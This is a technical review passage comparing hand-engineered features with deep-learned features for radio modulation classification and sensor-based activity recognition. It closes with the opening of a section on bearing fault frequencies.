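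c₄ = mean(x⁴) − 3 · [mean(x²)]²

For Gaussian noise of power σ², the mean of x⁴ is 3σ⁴, so the fourth-order cumulant c₄ is zero. Cumulants of independent signals add, so Gaussian noise leaves a signal's expected c₄ unchanged.

Digital signals also have a rhythm, since the transmitter moves to a new symbol at regular intervals. A cyclic cumulant measures how strongly a cumulant rises and falls at one particular frequency. Snoap, Popescu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Capsule Networks and Cyclic Cumulants*, give the frequencies at which a typical digital signal can have one:

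α = (n − 2m) · f₀ ± k/T₀

Here n is the order (the number of samples multiplied together), and m is the number of those samples in which the sign of Q is reversed. T₀ is the symbol duration and k is an integer. The carrier offset f₀ is the difference between the carrier's true frequency and the frequency the receiver is tuned to. Snoap and colleagues compute cyclic cumulants of orders 2, 4 and 6, which gives up to 165 numbers per signal.

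The immunity of cumulants to Gaussian noise is exact only for an endless recording. In a short one, noise makes the estimates scatter, and higher powers make the scatter worse. Squaring a sample s + n, where s is signal and n is noise, gives

(s + n)² = s² + 2sn + n²

so the noise now appears twice, once multiplied by the signal and once by itself. The table shows the effect on a signal of constant amplitude in independent Gaussian noise, calculated from the full expansions. Every entry is a signal-to-noise ratio.

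| Raw samples | Squared | Fourth power | Fourth power, average of 128 samples | Fourth power, average of 32,768 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 14 dB | 8 dB | 29 dB | 53 dB |
| 10 dB | 4 dB | −4 dB | 17 dB | 41 dB |
| 0 dB | −8 dB | −23 dB | −2 dB | 22 dB |
| −10 dB | −24 dB | −55 dB | −34 dB | −10 dB |

At 0 dB, the fourth power of the signal is useless in a window of 128 samples but excellent in one of 32,768. As the raw SNR falls from 20 to −10 dB, the SNR of the fourth power falls by 63 dB.

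Filtering the samples before taking their fourth power greatly improves the SNR. Suppose each symbol lasts eight samples and the receiver knows where symbols begin. Averaging within each symbol first raises the SNR from 0 to 9 dB. Taking the fourth power of the 16 symbol averages and averaging the results gives about 7 dB, compared with −2 dB for the same window without the filter. A convolutional network can learn this order because it applies its filters before its non-linear functions. An expert can choose the same order, but a simple list of moments of the received samples omits the filtering.

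### Eleven modulations in 128 samples

O'Shea and colleagues tested learned features on short windows of 128 samples, each holding between 8 and 16 symbols. They used the open-source toolkit GNU Radio to generate eight digital and three analogue modulations carrying real text and speech. Their simulated channel added Gaussian noise, drift in the clocks and carrier frequencies, and the fading that occurs when reflections of a signal overlap. They trained on about 96,000 windows and tested on 64,000, spread evenly over signal-to-noise ratios from about −20 to +20 dB.

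An early version of the paper compared a convolutional network on raw samples with several shallow models, including a decision tree and a support vector machine. The shallow models received the first two moments of the first four powers of the signal, its amplitude and its phase. The network matched their accuracy at SNRs 5 to 10 dB lower throughout the range.

In the final version, O'Shea and colleagues used a revised set of 32 expert features and also trained a neural network on them. The raw-sample network's lead shrank to 2.5 to 5 dB at low SNR, and above +5 dB the two approaches had similar accuracy. About half of the original advantage therefore depended on which expert features and classifier the network was compared with. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that even the final comparison doesn't cover the best existing expert systems.

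The raw-sample network's remaining lead is where the table above predicts that powers of unfiltered samples will do worst. At 0 dB, the network identified almost every class well, while the models on expert features confused many of them. The network's accuracy was about 50% at −6 dB, where the noise has four times the power of the signal, compared with 9% for guessing. At −10 dB, it recognised only a few classes.

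The final version also gives 87.4% accuracy across all signal-to-noise ratios, which cannot be an average over the whole test range. The published data have 20 evenly spaced levels, 8 of them at −6 dB or lower. If accuracy is at most 50% at those 8, the average cannot exceed 80%, even with perfect accuracy at the other 12. The early version's overall figure of 64.4% is more plausible.

Some errors remained at +18 dB, mostly 8PSK labelled as QPSK and broadcast FM labelled as AM. Confusing FM with AM is unavoidable when the speaker pauses, since both schemes then transmit a bare carrier. O'Shea and colleagues explain the 8PSK errors by noting that a run of symbols may happen to use only four of the eight phases, spaced as in QPSK. With eight random symbols this happens less than 1% of the time, so it can explain only a few of these errors.

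The choice of deep network can matter as much as the choice between deep and shallow. In *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments*, Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux (2020) trained five networks on the same raw samples, with seven modulations and windows of 1,024 samples. Between 0 and 30 dB, their own network had an advantage of about 5 dB over the best earlier design, with fewer than half as many parameters. Another of the networks, with 256,000 parameters, scored 14%, no better than guessing. A reported 5 dB advantage for "deep learning" over expert features is therefore hard to interpret unless the report specifies which network and which features it compared.

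### The Army's signal classification challenge

In 2018 the US Army's Rapid Capabilities Office held a contest with far more data. Its training set had 4.32 million signals of 1,024 samples each, in 24 classes, one of which was pure noise. The SNR took six values from −10 to +10 dB. The winning team, from The Aerospace Corporation, describes the features it used in *Expert RF Feature Extraction to Win the Army RCO AI Signal Classification* (Logue, Valles and colleagues, 2019).

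The organisers scored each entry by the probabilities it gave to the correct classes:

score = 100 / (1 + L)

L is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the entry gave to the correct class. An entry that gives all 24 classes equal probability scores 23.9, and only an entry that always gives the correct class a probability of 1 scores 100.

The team's expert features alone scored 65.3 on held-out training data. Combining them with a deep convolutional network on raw samples and adjusting the confidence levels raised the score to 76.4, and the geometric mean of p from 59% to 73%. Logue and colleagues leave the deep network's separate results to a companion paper, so these scores don't show how much the expert features added to the network.

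The model that scored 65.3 was also not strictly shallow. Logue and colleagues call their two classifiers shallow because both received only expert features, but one was a neural network with two hidden layers. The other, an ensemble of 300 decision trees, did worse on data like the training set.

Many of the features relied on detailed knowledge of radio. To compute some of them, the team tried every symbol length and pulse shape in the contest, applied the matching filter and kept the combination with the highest estimated SNR. They then measured how far the recovered symbols lay from the ideal points of nine different modulations. Other features were counts of how often the signal took each phase or crossed zero. The team computed up to 3,241 features for each signal.

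The contest was unusually favourable to these formulas. The signals had only four symbol lengths, a fixed strength, and no phase or carrier offset. Without offsets, the recovered symbols line up with the ideal points immediately. For one modulation, the team also used a trick that they say would fail on real signals. The combined system was right more than 63% of the time at −10 dB, far better than the network of O'Shea and colleagues, but it had eight times as many samples and no fading or drift.

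The contest's two test sets provide evidence about unfamiliar data. On the first, the deep network gave very low and inconsistent scores, and the team estimated that only about half of the signals resembled the training data. They submitted the decision trees on expert features instead, and only one competitor did better, by 0.8 points. The organisers disclosed that the second set was 95% like the training data, and the hybrid won on that set. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the organisers hadn't said how the first set differed, and the team gives no matched scores for the two methods. It does show that the ranking of the same models changed with how closely the test data resembled the training data.

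### When the carrier offset changes

The carrier offset that the Army's data lacked is present in nearly every real reception. A receiver tuned slightly off the carrier records

x(t) = a · s(t) · e^(i(2πf₀t + φ)) + w(t)

where a is the amplitude, s the transmitted signal, φ a fixed phase and w the noise. The exponential rotates every sample by an angle that grows with time, so the four points of QPSK smear into a circle. It carries no information about the modulation and can occur without any added noise.

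Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux trained their network on signals without carrier offsets and tested it with offsets of increasing size. Accuracy began to fall at an offset of about 0.0001 and collapsed by 0.01. If these are fractions of the sampling rate, an offset of 0.0001 rotates the signal by a tenth of a revolution over the 1,024 samples, and an offset of 0.01 rotates it by ten revolutions. After a little further training on signals with offsets, the network performed well again, even at large offsets.

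Snoap and colleagues used the same weakness to compare expert features with raw samples. They took two public collections, from 2018 and 2022, each with 112,000 simulated signals. Both contain the same eight modulations, in windows of 32,768 samples with similar ranges of noise and symbol length. The carrier offset is at most 0.001 of the sampling rate in either direction in the 2018 collection, but between 0.01 and 0.02 in the 2022 collection, so training on one collection doesn't expose a network to the offsets in the other.

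Two of the classifiers tested were capsule networks, which are convolutional networks with a separate branch for every class. One received cyclic cumulants and the other raw samples. A third classifier, which had no training, compared the measured cumulants with their theoretical values and chose the closest modulation. The entries are accuracies.

| Classifier | Tested on 2018 signals | Tested on 2022 signals |
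|---|---|---|
| Closest theoretical cumulants | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Network on raw samples, trained on 2018 signals | 97.5% | 23.7% |
| Network on raw samples, trained on 2022 signals | 25.7% | 97.7% |
| Network on cyclic cumulants, trained on 2018 signals | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Network on cyclic cumulants, trained on 2022 signals | 91.6% | 92.5% |

On signals like those in training, the network that used raw samples made about a third as many errors as the one that used cumulants. On the other collection, the raw-sample network's accuracy fell by more than 70 points, to about twice the 12.5% expected from guessing. The cumulant network's accuracy stayed within a point in both directions. Both networks are deep and of the same general type, so the features must account for most of the difference.

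Learning still improved on the expert's decision rule. In the 2018 collection, the untrained classifier that used this rule recognised 72.5% of 16QAM signals, 41.7% of 64QAM and 55.9% of 256QAM. A deep network given cumulants, which are hand-engineered features, recognised 97.5%, 62.3% and 74% of the same signals after training only on the 2022 collection. It was the most reliable system in this experiment.

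Cyclic cumulants still work when the carrier offset changes because the change moves them to other frequencies, given by the formula for α, without affecting their strength. The software estimates the offset and symbol rate from the signal, then measures each cumulant at its new frequency, so the classifier receives almost the same numbers as before. This takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per signal on a laptop and needs long windows for accurate estimates.

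The raw-sample network has no such step. According to *Using Capsule Networks to Classify Digitally Modulated Signals with Raw I/Q Data* (Latshaw, Popescu and colleagues, 2022), a filter in the network's second layer spans 220 samples. Over that span, the offset turns the phase by less than a quarter of a revolution in the 2018 signals and by two to four revolutions in the 2022 signals. A filter fitted to the slow turn will respond quite differently to the fast one, even if the modulation and the noise are the same.

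Latshaw and colleagues also trained the network on a mixture of the two collections, and it classified held-out signals from the mixture with 94.5% accuracy. Its design can therefore handle both ranges of offset if both occur in training. Snoap and colleagues doubt that more data is a general solution, because symbol rates and offsets can take infinitely many values. That doubt seems too strong for carrier offsets alone, because Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux covered offsets from a millionth of the sampling rate to half of it in each direction, and half is the largest offset that a sampled signal can show. The objection is stronger for properties that nobody thought to vary in training.

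*Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals* (Snoap, 2025), a dissertation completed in 2023, tests networks on signals that differ from their training data in several properties at once. Snoap trained two standard networks on RadioML 2018, a widely used collection from O'Shea's group, and tested them on the 2018 signals described above, cut into shorter windows. Accuracy stayed near 20% even for the cleanest signals, so noise can't have been the main problem. With the training and test sets swapped, accuracy reached 50% to 60% on signals above 0 dB. The networks had then learned from more varied symbol rates, pulse shapes and power levels, which probably helped.

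### Squaring inside the network

One remedy is to estimate the carrier offset and remove it before passing the signal to the network. Snoap tried this with a detector that finds the occupied band, filters out the noise around it and shifts its centre to zero frequency. In the 2018 collection, the detector's estimates were off by just under 0.001 on average, but the original offsets averaged only 0.0005, so re-centring probably made them larger.

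Snoap then built networks with layers that compute powers of the signal. A squaring layer turns each pair of samples into

I′ = I² − Q²  and  Q′ = 2IQ

which is the square of I + iQ. A second layer computes the cube, and a third takes the Fourier transform, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency. Two squaring layers in a row give the fourth power, and squaring followed by cubing gives the sixth. None of these layers has anything to learn. Ordinary convolutional layers then process their outputs and choose the class.

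The table compares these networks with an ordinary raw-sample network, all on re-centred signals. The first year in each heading identifies the training collection, and the second identifies the test collection.

| Network and scaling of its input | 2018 → 2018 | 2018 → 2022 | 2022 → 2018 | 2022 → 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, total power set to 1 | 67.7% | 68.0% | 62.5% | 72.1% |
| Ordinary, signal power set to 1 | 68.7% | 34.5% | 60.2% | 69.9% |
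| With power layers, total power set to 1 | 89.8% | 78.2% | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| With power layers, both scalings | 90.4% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 92.1% |

With total power set to 1, re-centring recovered most of the accuracy that the ordinary network had lost on the other collection, but its accuracy on familiar signals fell from over 97% to about 70%. Larger offsets can't explain the whole drop, because it also occurred on the 2022 signals, whose offsets the detector reduced more than tenfold. The filtering and rescaling may have removed details that the network had relied on.

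The first network with power layers transferred well on five of the eight modulations and lost accuracy only on the three QAM schemes. These schemes differ in the details of how their amplitudes are distributed, and scaling the total power of signal and noise to 1 obscures that difference to a degree that depends on the noise. The second network also received a version scaled so that the power of the signal alone was 1. When this version was raised to high powers, the results fluctuated so much with the noise that Snoap had to scale them down to keep training stable. At worst, the second network was 4 points better than the untrained classifier and 7 points behind the best result with cyclic cumulants, and it did not need exact estimates of offset or symbol rate.

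Snoap suggests that these layers turn the problem into one that suits convolutional networks. In the raw samples, the evidence for a modulation is spread over the whole window. Raising the samples to a power and taking the Fourier transform concentrates that evidence into a few sharp peaks. A change of carrier offset only moves the peaks, so a convolutional filter can still find them. It is still an open question why ordinary networks don't learn to square their inputs, though Snoap suspects that stacks of convolutions make such functions hard to find.

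Researchers still add such formulas to new networks. Crasmaru (2026), in *CNet*, built a network that calculates with complex numbers throughout and tested it on O'Shea's 11 modulations. A larger version only memorised the training set. Crasmaru also added a layer that multiplies each sample by an earlier one with the sign of Q reversed, which turns the steady rotation of a carrier offset into a constant factor. This layer and a frequency spectrum computed from its output raised accuracy over all noise levels only slightly, from about 47% to 49%. Crasmaru trained only on signals at 6 dB or above, so these overall figures aren't comparable with those of networks trained at every noise level.

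### From simulated signals to real receptions

Simulated signals are useful for training only if the network also works on signals from a real receiver. In *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance*, Scholl (2022) tested this on 20 kinds of shortwave transmission, including Morse code, voice, weather fax and several forms of radioteletype. Scholl trained a nine-layer convolutional network on 120,000 simulated signals and tested it on about 135,000 windows recorded through a public receiver at the University of Twente. The recordings came from many transmitters, in different seasons and at different times of day.

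Scholl repeated the training with eleven simulated collections, each with one more imperfection than the last. Training on clean signals alone gave just over 40% accuracy on the real recordings, and the best collections gave 95% at high SNR. Adding random carrier offsets of up to 250 Hz brought one of the largest gains. That limit is 0.042 of Scholl's sampling rate of 6,000 samples per second, more than twice the largest offset in the 2022 collection. Raw-sample networks can therefore cope with large offsets in real receptions when their training covers the range.

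Training on noisy signals also helped. Training at 5 to 25 dB SNR improved the network's accuracy even on recordings below 5 dB, and adding training signals down to −15 dB improved it further. The kind of noise mattered less. Adding sharp bursts, like those from lightning, to some training signals slightly raised accuracy at high SNR and slightly lowered it at low SNR. Simulating the receiver's filter gave a large gain at low SNR, and simulating fading generally helped with all three of the fading models Scholl used.

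Scholl's experiment supports training on simulated data, but it had no classifier with expert features, so it can't rank the two approaches. Alexander (2017), in *OFDM Modulation Recognition Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared them on signals sent over the air between radios at a shared test site. The eight classes were four ordinary modulations and multi-carrier versions of the same four, which spread the data over many carriers. A support vector machine on cumulants recognised 99% of the multi-carrier signals and 93% of the ordinary ones. A convolutional network on raw samples recognised 99% of signals across all eight classes.

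The gap widened when the receiver didn't know the SNR. When Alexander trained both classifiers on a mix of signal strengths, the network did significantly better than the support vector machine. Cumulants of the received samples depend on how much of the power is noise, so no single set of class boundaries suits every SNR. However, the training and test signals came from the same site and equipment, so it's unclear how either classifier would perform with another transmitter or a different carrier offset.

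## Recognising activities from phone and wrist motion sensors

No known equation describes the sensor signal from climbing stairs, as one can for a radio signal. People climb at different speeds and carry their phones in different pockets, so experts choose movement features partly by trial and error. Networks usually learn from a few dozen volunteers. Most of the evidence from these sensors concerns changes of person and device rather than controlled amounts of noise.

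### From readings to features

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, often 50 or 100 times a second. Even at rest it registers gravity, 9.8 m/s², divided among the axes according to the device's tilt. Many devices also have a gyroscope, which measures how fast they turn. For each window of a few seconds, software computes the same features for every channel (each axis of each sensor).

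*A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (Pebrianto, 2026) uses a typical set of 17 features per channel. Fourteen summarise the values in the window, for example by their mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zero crossings. The other three are the spectrum's strongest frequency, its average frequency and how evenly its power is spread across frequencies.

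Noise affects some of these features much more than others. In a five-second window of 250 readings, with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the error in the mean is only about 0.06σ because most of the noise cancels. The variance rises by σ² on average, however long the window is, and the largest of the 250 noise values is typically almost 3σ. Zero crossings can be even more misleading. The bounce of someone walking at two steps a second crosses its average about 20 times in the window, while pure noise from a motionless wrist crosses its average about 125 times.

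Averaging can't remove the error caused by a change in tilt, because that error is constant. Tilting the device by 10° can add 1.7 m/s² of gravity to every reading on an axis that was horizontal. Designers often add a channel for the overall magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²), because it doesn't depend on tilt.

In *Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind *DeepSense*) measured such effects directly. Mild Gaussian noise could change feature values by more than 20%, a rotation of less than 10° by more than 12%, and a small shift in time by more than 8%. The families of features also reacted differently, with some staying fairly stable under one disturbance but changing sharply under another.

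The researchers conclude that hand-engineered features are not consistently robust. But they measured changes in the features, not in a classifier's predictions. If running produces a hundred times the variance of standing, a 20% change in variance won't make a classifier confuse the two. They also measured only hand-engineered features, so their results can't show whether learned features are more stable.

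### DeepSense and the case for learning

*DeepSense* argues that real sensor noise is hard to describe because the errors of a phone's motion sensors are non-linear and each error is related to the ones before it. A method that assumes simpler noise will be only as accurate as that assumption. Yao therefore let a network learn both how to handle the noise and which features to use.

The system splits five seconds of readings into 20 intervals and takes the Fourier transform of each. Three convolutional layers process each sensor's data separately, and three more combine the results. A recurrent network then reads the intervals in order, carrying information forward to track the movement over time. The first convolutional layers therefore receive the output of an expert-designed formula rather than raw readings.

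The activity test used recordings from nine people carrying six types of phone and watch. Yao trained on eight people, tested on the ninth, and repeated this for each person. *DeepSense* averaged 94.2% accuracy over six activities, such as cycling and climbing stairs. It beat a random forest and a support vector machine that used hand-engineered features by at least 10%.

This is good evidence that the system coped with new users, but weaker evidence that learned features were the reason, because *DeepSense* also beat two earlier deep models by at least 10%. The experiment didn't control the noise the devices produced, so it can't show how the lead would change as noise increased.

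Yao's most direct test of noise was estimating a car's position, rather than a classification task. Software can do this by integrating the car's acceleration twice, but a constant error b in the acceleration grows into a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.05 m/s² puts the estimate 90 metres off after a minute. Over 253 drives, *DeepSense* missed the final position by an average of 40 metres, compared with 607 metres for a conventional method using the same kinds of sensor. Yao deliberately left out the GPS fixes and other outside information that engineers normally use to correct the drift, which made the task unusually hard for the conventional method.

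### When the same person is in both sets

*DeepSense* could also identify the wearer among the nine people from five seconds of movement, with 99.7% accuracy. Motion data evidently contain a strong personal signature, which distorts any test that splits windows at random.

Suppose a random split puts one window from a person's walk in the training set and the next window in the test set. The classifier then only has to recognise that person's walk, on that day, with the strap in that position. If the windows overlap, the two sets also share some readings. Data from machine bearings can leak between training and test sets in a similar way.

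Models can score much higher when the data are split at random than when they are tested on people left out of training. Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization*, cite two earlier examples. Gholamiangonabadi and colleagues measured 99.85% accuracy for deep models with a random split, but 85.1% when they held out one person at a time. For hand-engineered features, Bragança and colleagues measured corresponding figures of 98% and 85.4%. Pebrianto tested one network with both methods, and the random split raised its F1 score by 3.3 points on one dataset and 9.3 on another.

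A much larger survey suggests such gaps are normal. Burzer, King and colleagues (2026), in *HARENA*, tested 16 networks and three older classifiers on 29 datasets. They compared scores on held-out windows from people in the training set with scores on new people, after removing training windows that overlapped the held-out ones. The median drop was 15.0 points. Drops ranged from 3.9 points on UCI-HAR, a laboratory dataset of people with a phone at the waist, to 50.5 points on a set of phone recordings from 51 people.

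The number of participants, which ranged from 4 to 94 across the datasets, was almost unrelated to the size of the drop (rank correlation −0.07). The small drops came from laboratory recordings with scripted activities and a fixed sensor position. Two of the three largest drops came from recordings of daily life and from a dataset that mixes several devices and body positions.

Random splits may also have contributed to the impression that deep models are better. Bento and colleagues list four earlier comparisons in which convolutional networks beat older methods, all using randomly shuffled data. When other researchers tested the models on people whose data was not used for training, the older methods mostly performed about as well as the networks and sometimes better.

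### One comparison, four tests

Bento and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these conditions. They took accelerometer recordings from five public datasets with 9 to 19 people each, resampled them to 50 readings a second and reduced the labels to walking, running, sitting, standing and stairs. This gave 43,511 non-overlapping five-second windows, each with four channels, one for each axis and one for the magnitude.

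A software library computed 192 features from each window of sensor readings. Two shallow models, logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, took these features as input. Three convolutional networks took the readings instead, and three hybrids took both. Bento and colleagues averaged each model's results over nine combinations of training settings.

The random split held out 30% of the windows in each dataset for testing, and the new-user test held out about 30% of the people. The held-out dataset test used four datasets for training and the fifth for testing. The hardest test used a single dataset for training and another for testing. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

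| Model | Random split | New users | Held-out dataset | One training dataset | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on features | 90.5 | 87.1 | 71.9 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
| One hidden layer on features | 92.9 | 87.1 | 70.1 | 51.5 | 69.6 |
| Basic convolutional network | 92.1 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
| Deeper convolutional network (ResNet) | 92.5 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.6 | 65.0 |
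| Basic network plus features (hybrid) | 93.5 | 85.3 | 67.7 | 47.8 | 67.0 |

Bento and colleagues conclude that deep learning outperforms shallow models when the test data resemble the training data, but falls behind as the two diverge. Their results show this reversal, but deep learning's initial advantage depends on which shallow model it is compared with. On the random split, the network with one hidden layer scored 92.9%, above all three purely deep models, and only logistic regression scored below them. These differences are also small compared with the variation between datasets, which was about 5 points.

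Logistic regression's lead over the basic convolutional network shrank as the shift grew, from 6.3 points on new users to 5.0 on the held-out dataset and 2.7 after training on one dataset. The network's extra losses all came with the move to new users, where it lost 11.3 points and logistic regression lost 3.5. From there to the hardest test, logistic regression lost slightly more than the network. This pattern would make sense if the networks had learned the habits of the people in their training sets.

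The hybrids' results support that explanation. They scored highest on the random split (up to 93.8%), but under shift their average score fell between those of the two approaches. A hybrid receives all the inputs that logistic regression does, so its lower scores on new people can't come from missing information. Training apparently gave weight to learned features that worked on people in the training data but failed on others.

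The new-user test involved only about three to six people per dataset, so its exact figures are uncertain. The networks' results also varied more with the training settings, and their validation results were a poorer guide to performance elsewhere. This matters because engineers normally have only validation data to guide their choice.

Hand-engineered features didn't solve the problem either, because a score of 51% on five activities is too low for most uses. The raw-sample radio networks failed more abruptly on an unfamiliar collection, but radio engineers could cancel the change in carrier offset with a formula. No comparable formula converts one person's way of climbing stairs into another's, or a chest sensor's readings into an ankle sensor's.

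### More datasets and richer features

*HARENA* found the opposite on average. On new people, its best network scored a mean F1 of 74.4%, compared with 70.0% for a random forest on hand-engineered features. That network, a convolutional design from 2015, was the oldest of the 16 tested. But the forest beat it on 11 of the 29 datasets and had the highest score of all on six, compared with five for the network. The support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier never beat the network.

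The forest did much better when there were many channels. Its average rank among the 19 models was 6.1 with nine or more channels and 13.1 with fewer. The number of channels can't explain why Bento and colleagues found that hand-engineered features did better, since they used only four. The choice of features is a more likely reason, because Burzer and colleagues used the smallest set their software library offers, while Bento and colleagues used 192 features per window.

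Yao, Li and colleagues tested a forest with a richer set of features, including energy in frequency bands, quantiles and autocorrelation (how closely a signal resembles a delayed copy of itself). They compared it with 14 conventional deep networks on five datasets, and no network beat the forest on more than two datasets.

That is a strong result for an untuned forest, but the tests were small. One dataset had a single test person and another had two. The paper describes all its splits as subject-independent, but in Daphnet, a dataset of Parkinson's patients, the training set includes other recordings of two of the three test patients.

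Their own system, TCNet, treats the features as a starting point. A small network reads the raw window and predicts a correction for each family of features, roughly of the form

corrected feature = feature × (1 + s) + b

where s and b are limited in size. A further learned value decides how far to move from the original feature towards the corrected one. TCNet beat the forest on all five datasets, by 4.4 to 12.6 points of F1. Part of this lead may come from tuning, since they adjusted TCNet's learning rate for each dataset.

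How a hybrid combines its inputs seems to matter a great deal. On UCI-HAR, the forest scored 92.6% and TCNet scored 97.7%, but TCNet fell to 89.3% without the correction step. Simply combining the predictions of the forest and two networks gave about 90.8%, also worse than the forest alone. Bento and colleagues' hybrids, which placed both kinds of feature side by side, also did worse on new people than the hand-engineered features alone.

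Yao, Li and colleagues also tested whether a trained network had learned the features that experts design by hand. They used a linear formula to predict each hand-engineered feature from the internal values of TimesNet, a deep network for time series. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. Averaged over the datasets, R² was 0.49 for spectral features, 0.22 for basic statistics and −0.09 for autocorrelation. For band energies, it was 0.93 in an untrained copy of the network and 0.48 after training. Training therefore moved the network away from some of the experts' features rather than towards the full set, at least in a form that a linear formula can recover.

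### Added noise and missing sensors

Bento and colleagues tested distribution shift, not added noise. A direct test would add known amounts of noise or slow drift to the same windows, or remove a known number of readings, and run both kinds of model on the result, much as O'Shea and colleagues did with radio signals. None of *DeepSense*, *HARENA* or Pebrianto's comparison includes such a test.

Pebrianto tested the loss of a whole sensor. LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, used the 17 features per channel, while a network with convolutional and recurrent layers used the sensor readings directly. The KU-HAR dataset contains phone recordings of 18 activities from 89 people, and UCI-HAR contains recordings of six activities from 30 people. All tests used people who were not in the training data, and the entries are F1 scores in percent.

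| Dataset and model | Both sensors | Accelerometer only | Gyroscope only |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU-HAR, LightGBM on features | 85.7 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| KU-HAR, deep network | 80.1 | 78.8 | 74.1 |
| UCI-HAR, LightGBM on features | 92.9 | 88.6 | 81.6 |
| UCI-HAR, deep network | 93.5 | 93.0 | 84.6 |

Without the gyroscope, the network lost 1.3 points on KU-HAR and 0.5 on UCI-HAR, while LightGBM lost 7.0 and 4.3. The network also lost the least when only the gyroscope remained, though by just 0.1 points on KU-HAR. Despite its larger losses, LightGBM still scored 5.5 points higher than the network on KU-HAR with only the gyroscope, and the two were practically level with only the accelerometer.

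Pebrianto retrained the models for each set of sensors, so the table shows how well they perform with less information, not what happens when a sensor fails in use. The KU-HAR results are also uncertain. Scores varied by 6 to 13 points between groups of test participants, and Burzer and colleagues excluded the dataset from *HARENA* because of quality problems.

### Choosing features for stability

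In *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried removing features that change from person to person. They used wristbands that measure pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. They computed 340 features from each 30-second window, and a network used these to classify whether the wearer was under stress.

They trained on 32 healthy people and tested on 14 others, then on people with opioid use disorder, before or after their daily dose of methadone. Opioids alter the body's response to stress, so this is a real shift in the signal. For the stable set, they kept the 257 features with no statistically significant difference between any of the groups. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

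| Model | Healthy people | Before methadone | After methadone | Average of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, all 340 features | 76.7% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 67.1% |
| Standard network, 257 stable features | 78.1% | 62.8% | 68.5% | 65.6% |
| Attention network, all features | 80.6% | 58.4% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues' method | 83.7% | 71.8% | 78.2% | 75.0% |

The stable features did slightly worse than the full set on the shifted groups, even though Xiao and colleagues had selected them partly using data from those groups. They suggest that the selection removed features that varied between groups but still carried information about stress. Another likely reason is that a feature can have the same range of values in two groups but respond differently to stress in each. With only 14 or 15 sessions in each methadone group, the statistical tests would also have missed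 many real differences.

Every model in the table starts from hand-engineered features, so the differences come from which features it uses and how it learns. The attention network, which is more flexible than the standard network, did better on healthy people but about 10 points worse on the others. A ResNet, also more flexible, averaged 68.6% on the shifted groups, slightly above the standard network, so flexibility didn't always make results worse.

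The researchers' own method trains one network on everyone's data, identifies which weights matter for each person, and keeps those that matter for everyone. It scored 7.9 points higher than the standard network on the shifted groups, but reached only 61.8% on everyday recordings from nurses at work.

### Models pretrained on large collections

Networks may do badly on new people because they were trained on data from so few. Researchers have therefore pretrained networks on very large collections of sensor data without activity labels, hoping the learned features will be useful for many tasks. These networks are often called foundation models.

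Yao, Li and colleagues tested a network pretrained on accelerometer data from about 100,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study, who each wore the sensor on one wrist. During pretraining, the network had to detect whether software had reversed a window of data in time, shuffled its pieces or stretched parts of it. The researchers then kept the network fixed and trained only a classifier on its output. The entries are F1 scores in percent on people not in the training data.

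| Features and classifier | UCI-HAR | PAMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered features, random forest | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| Pretrained network, random forest | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| Pretrained network, small neural classifier | 92.6 | 87.2 |
| Same network with random weights, small neural classifier | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| Small version of TCNet, random forest | 93.8 | 90.2 |

The pretrained features never beat the hand-engineered ones. On PAMAP2, which uses sensors on the hand, chest and ankle, the pretrained features did slightly worse than the output of the same network with random weights. The small version of TCNet did best on UCI-HAR after pretraining on only 23 people, and on PAMAP2 after pretraining on only 8. However, PAMAP2 had just one test person, and the pretraining data came from a single wrist sensor, a setup that neither dataset matches. Adjusting all the network's weights to the new sensors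 might have given better results.

Broader comparisons are also mixed. *Foundation models for movement data* (2026) reports that foundation models had no consistent advantage over models trained directly on labelled examples for standard activity recognition, but did better on stress detection and at most sensor positions on the body. *OpenMHC* (2026) found that carefully tuned older methods such as XGBoost, another ensemble of decision trees, remained highly competitive on health data from 11,894 people. Those data include step counts and heart rates that devices compute from the raw signal, which deals with much of the sensor noise before the data reach any of the models.

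In *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) used more than 18.2 million hours of accelerometer recordings from around the world. They varied the amount of data, sensor position, sampling rate and window length, and evaluated the resulting models on 15 datasets. If *HARENA*'s findings apply here, the variety of the recordings may help the models recognise new users' activities more than the number of hours does.

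## Vibration signals from failing bearings

Experts can use physics to derive a formula for the rhythm of a bearing fault, as they can for a modulated radio carrier. But every bearing also vibrates in its own way, just as every person has their own walk, so a classifier can learn to recognise the bearing instead of the fault.

### From a damaged surface to a spectrum

In a ball bearing, balls roll between an inner race, which usually turns with the shaft, and a fixed outer race. If a pit forms in either race, each passing ball strikes it. Suppose the bearing has N balls of diameter *d*, their centres lie on a circle of diameter *D*, and the shaft turns *f* times a second. If the balls press straight outwards, the number of strikes per second is

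outer race: (N/2) · f · (1 − d/D)

inner race: (N/2) · f · (1 + d/D)

If a bearing has nine balls, each with a diameter 0.2 times the pitch diameter, and its shaft turns 30 times a second, the balls strike a pit in the outer race 108 times a second and a pit in the inner race 162 times a second.

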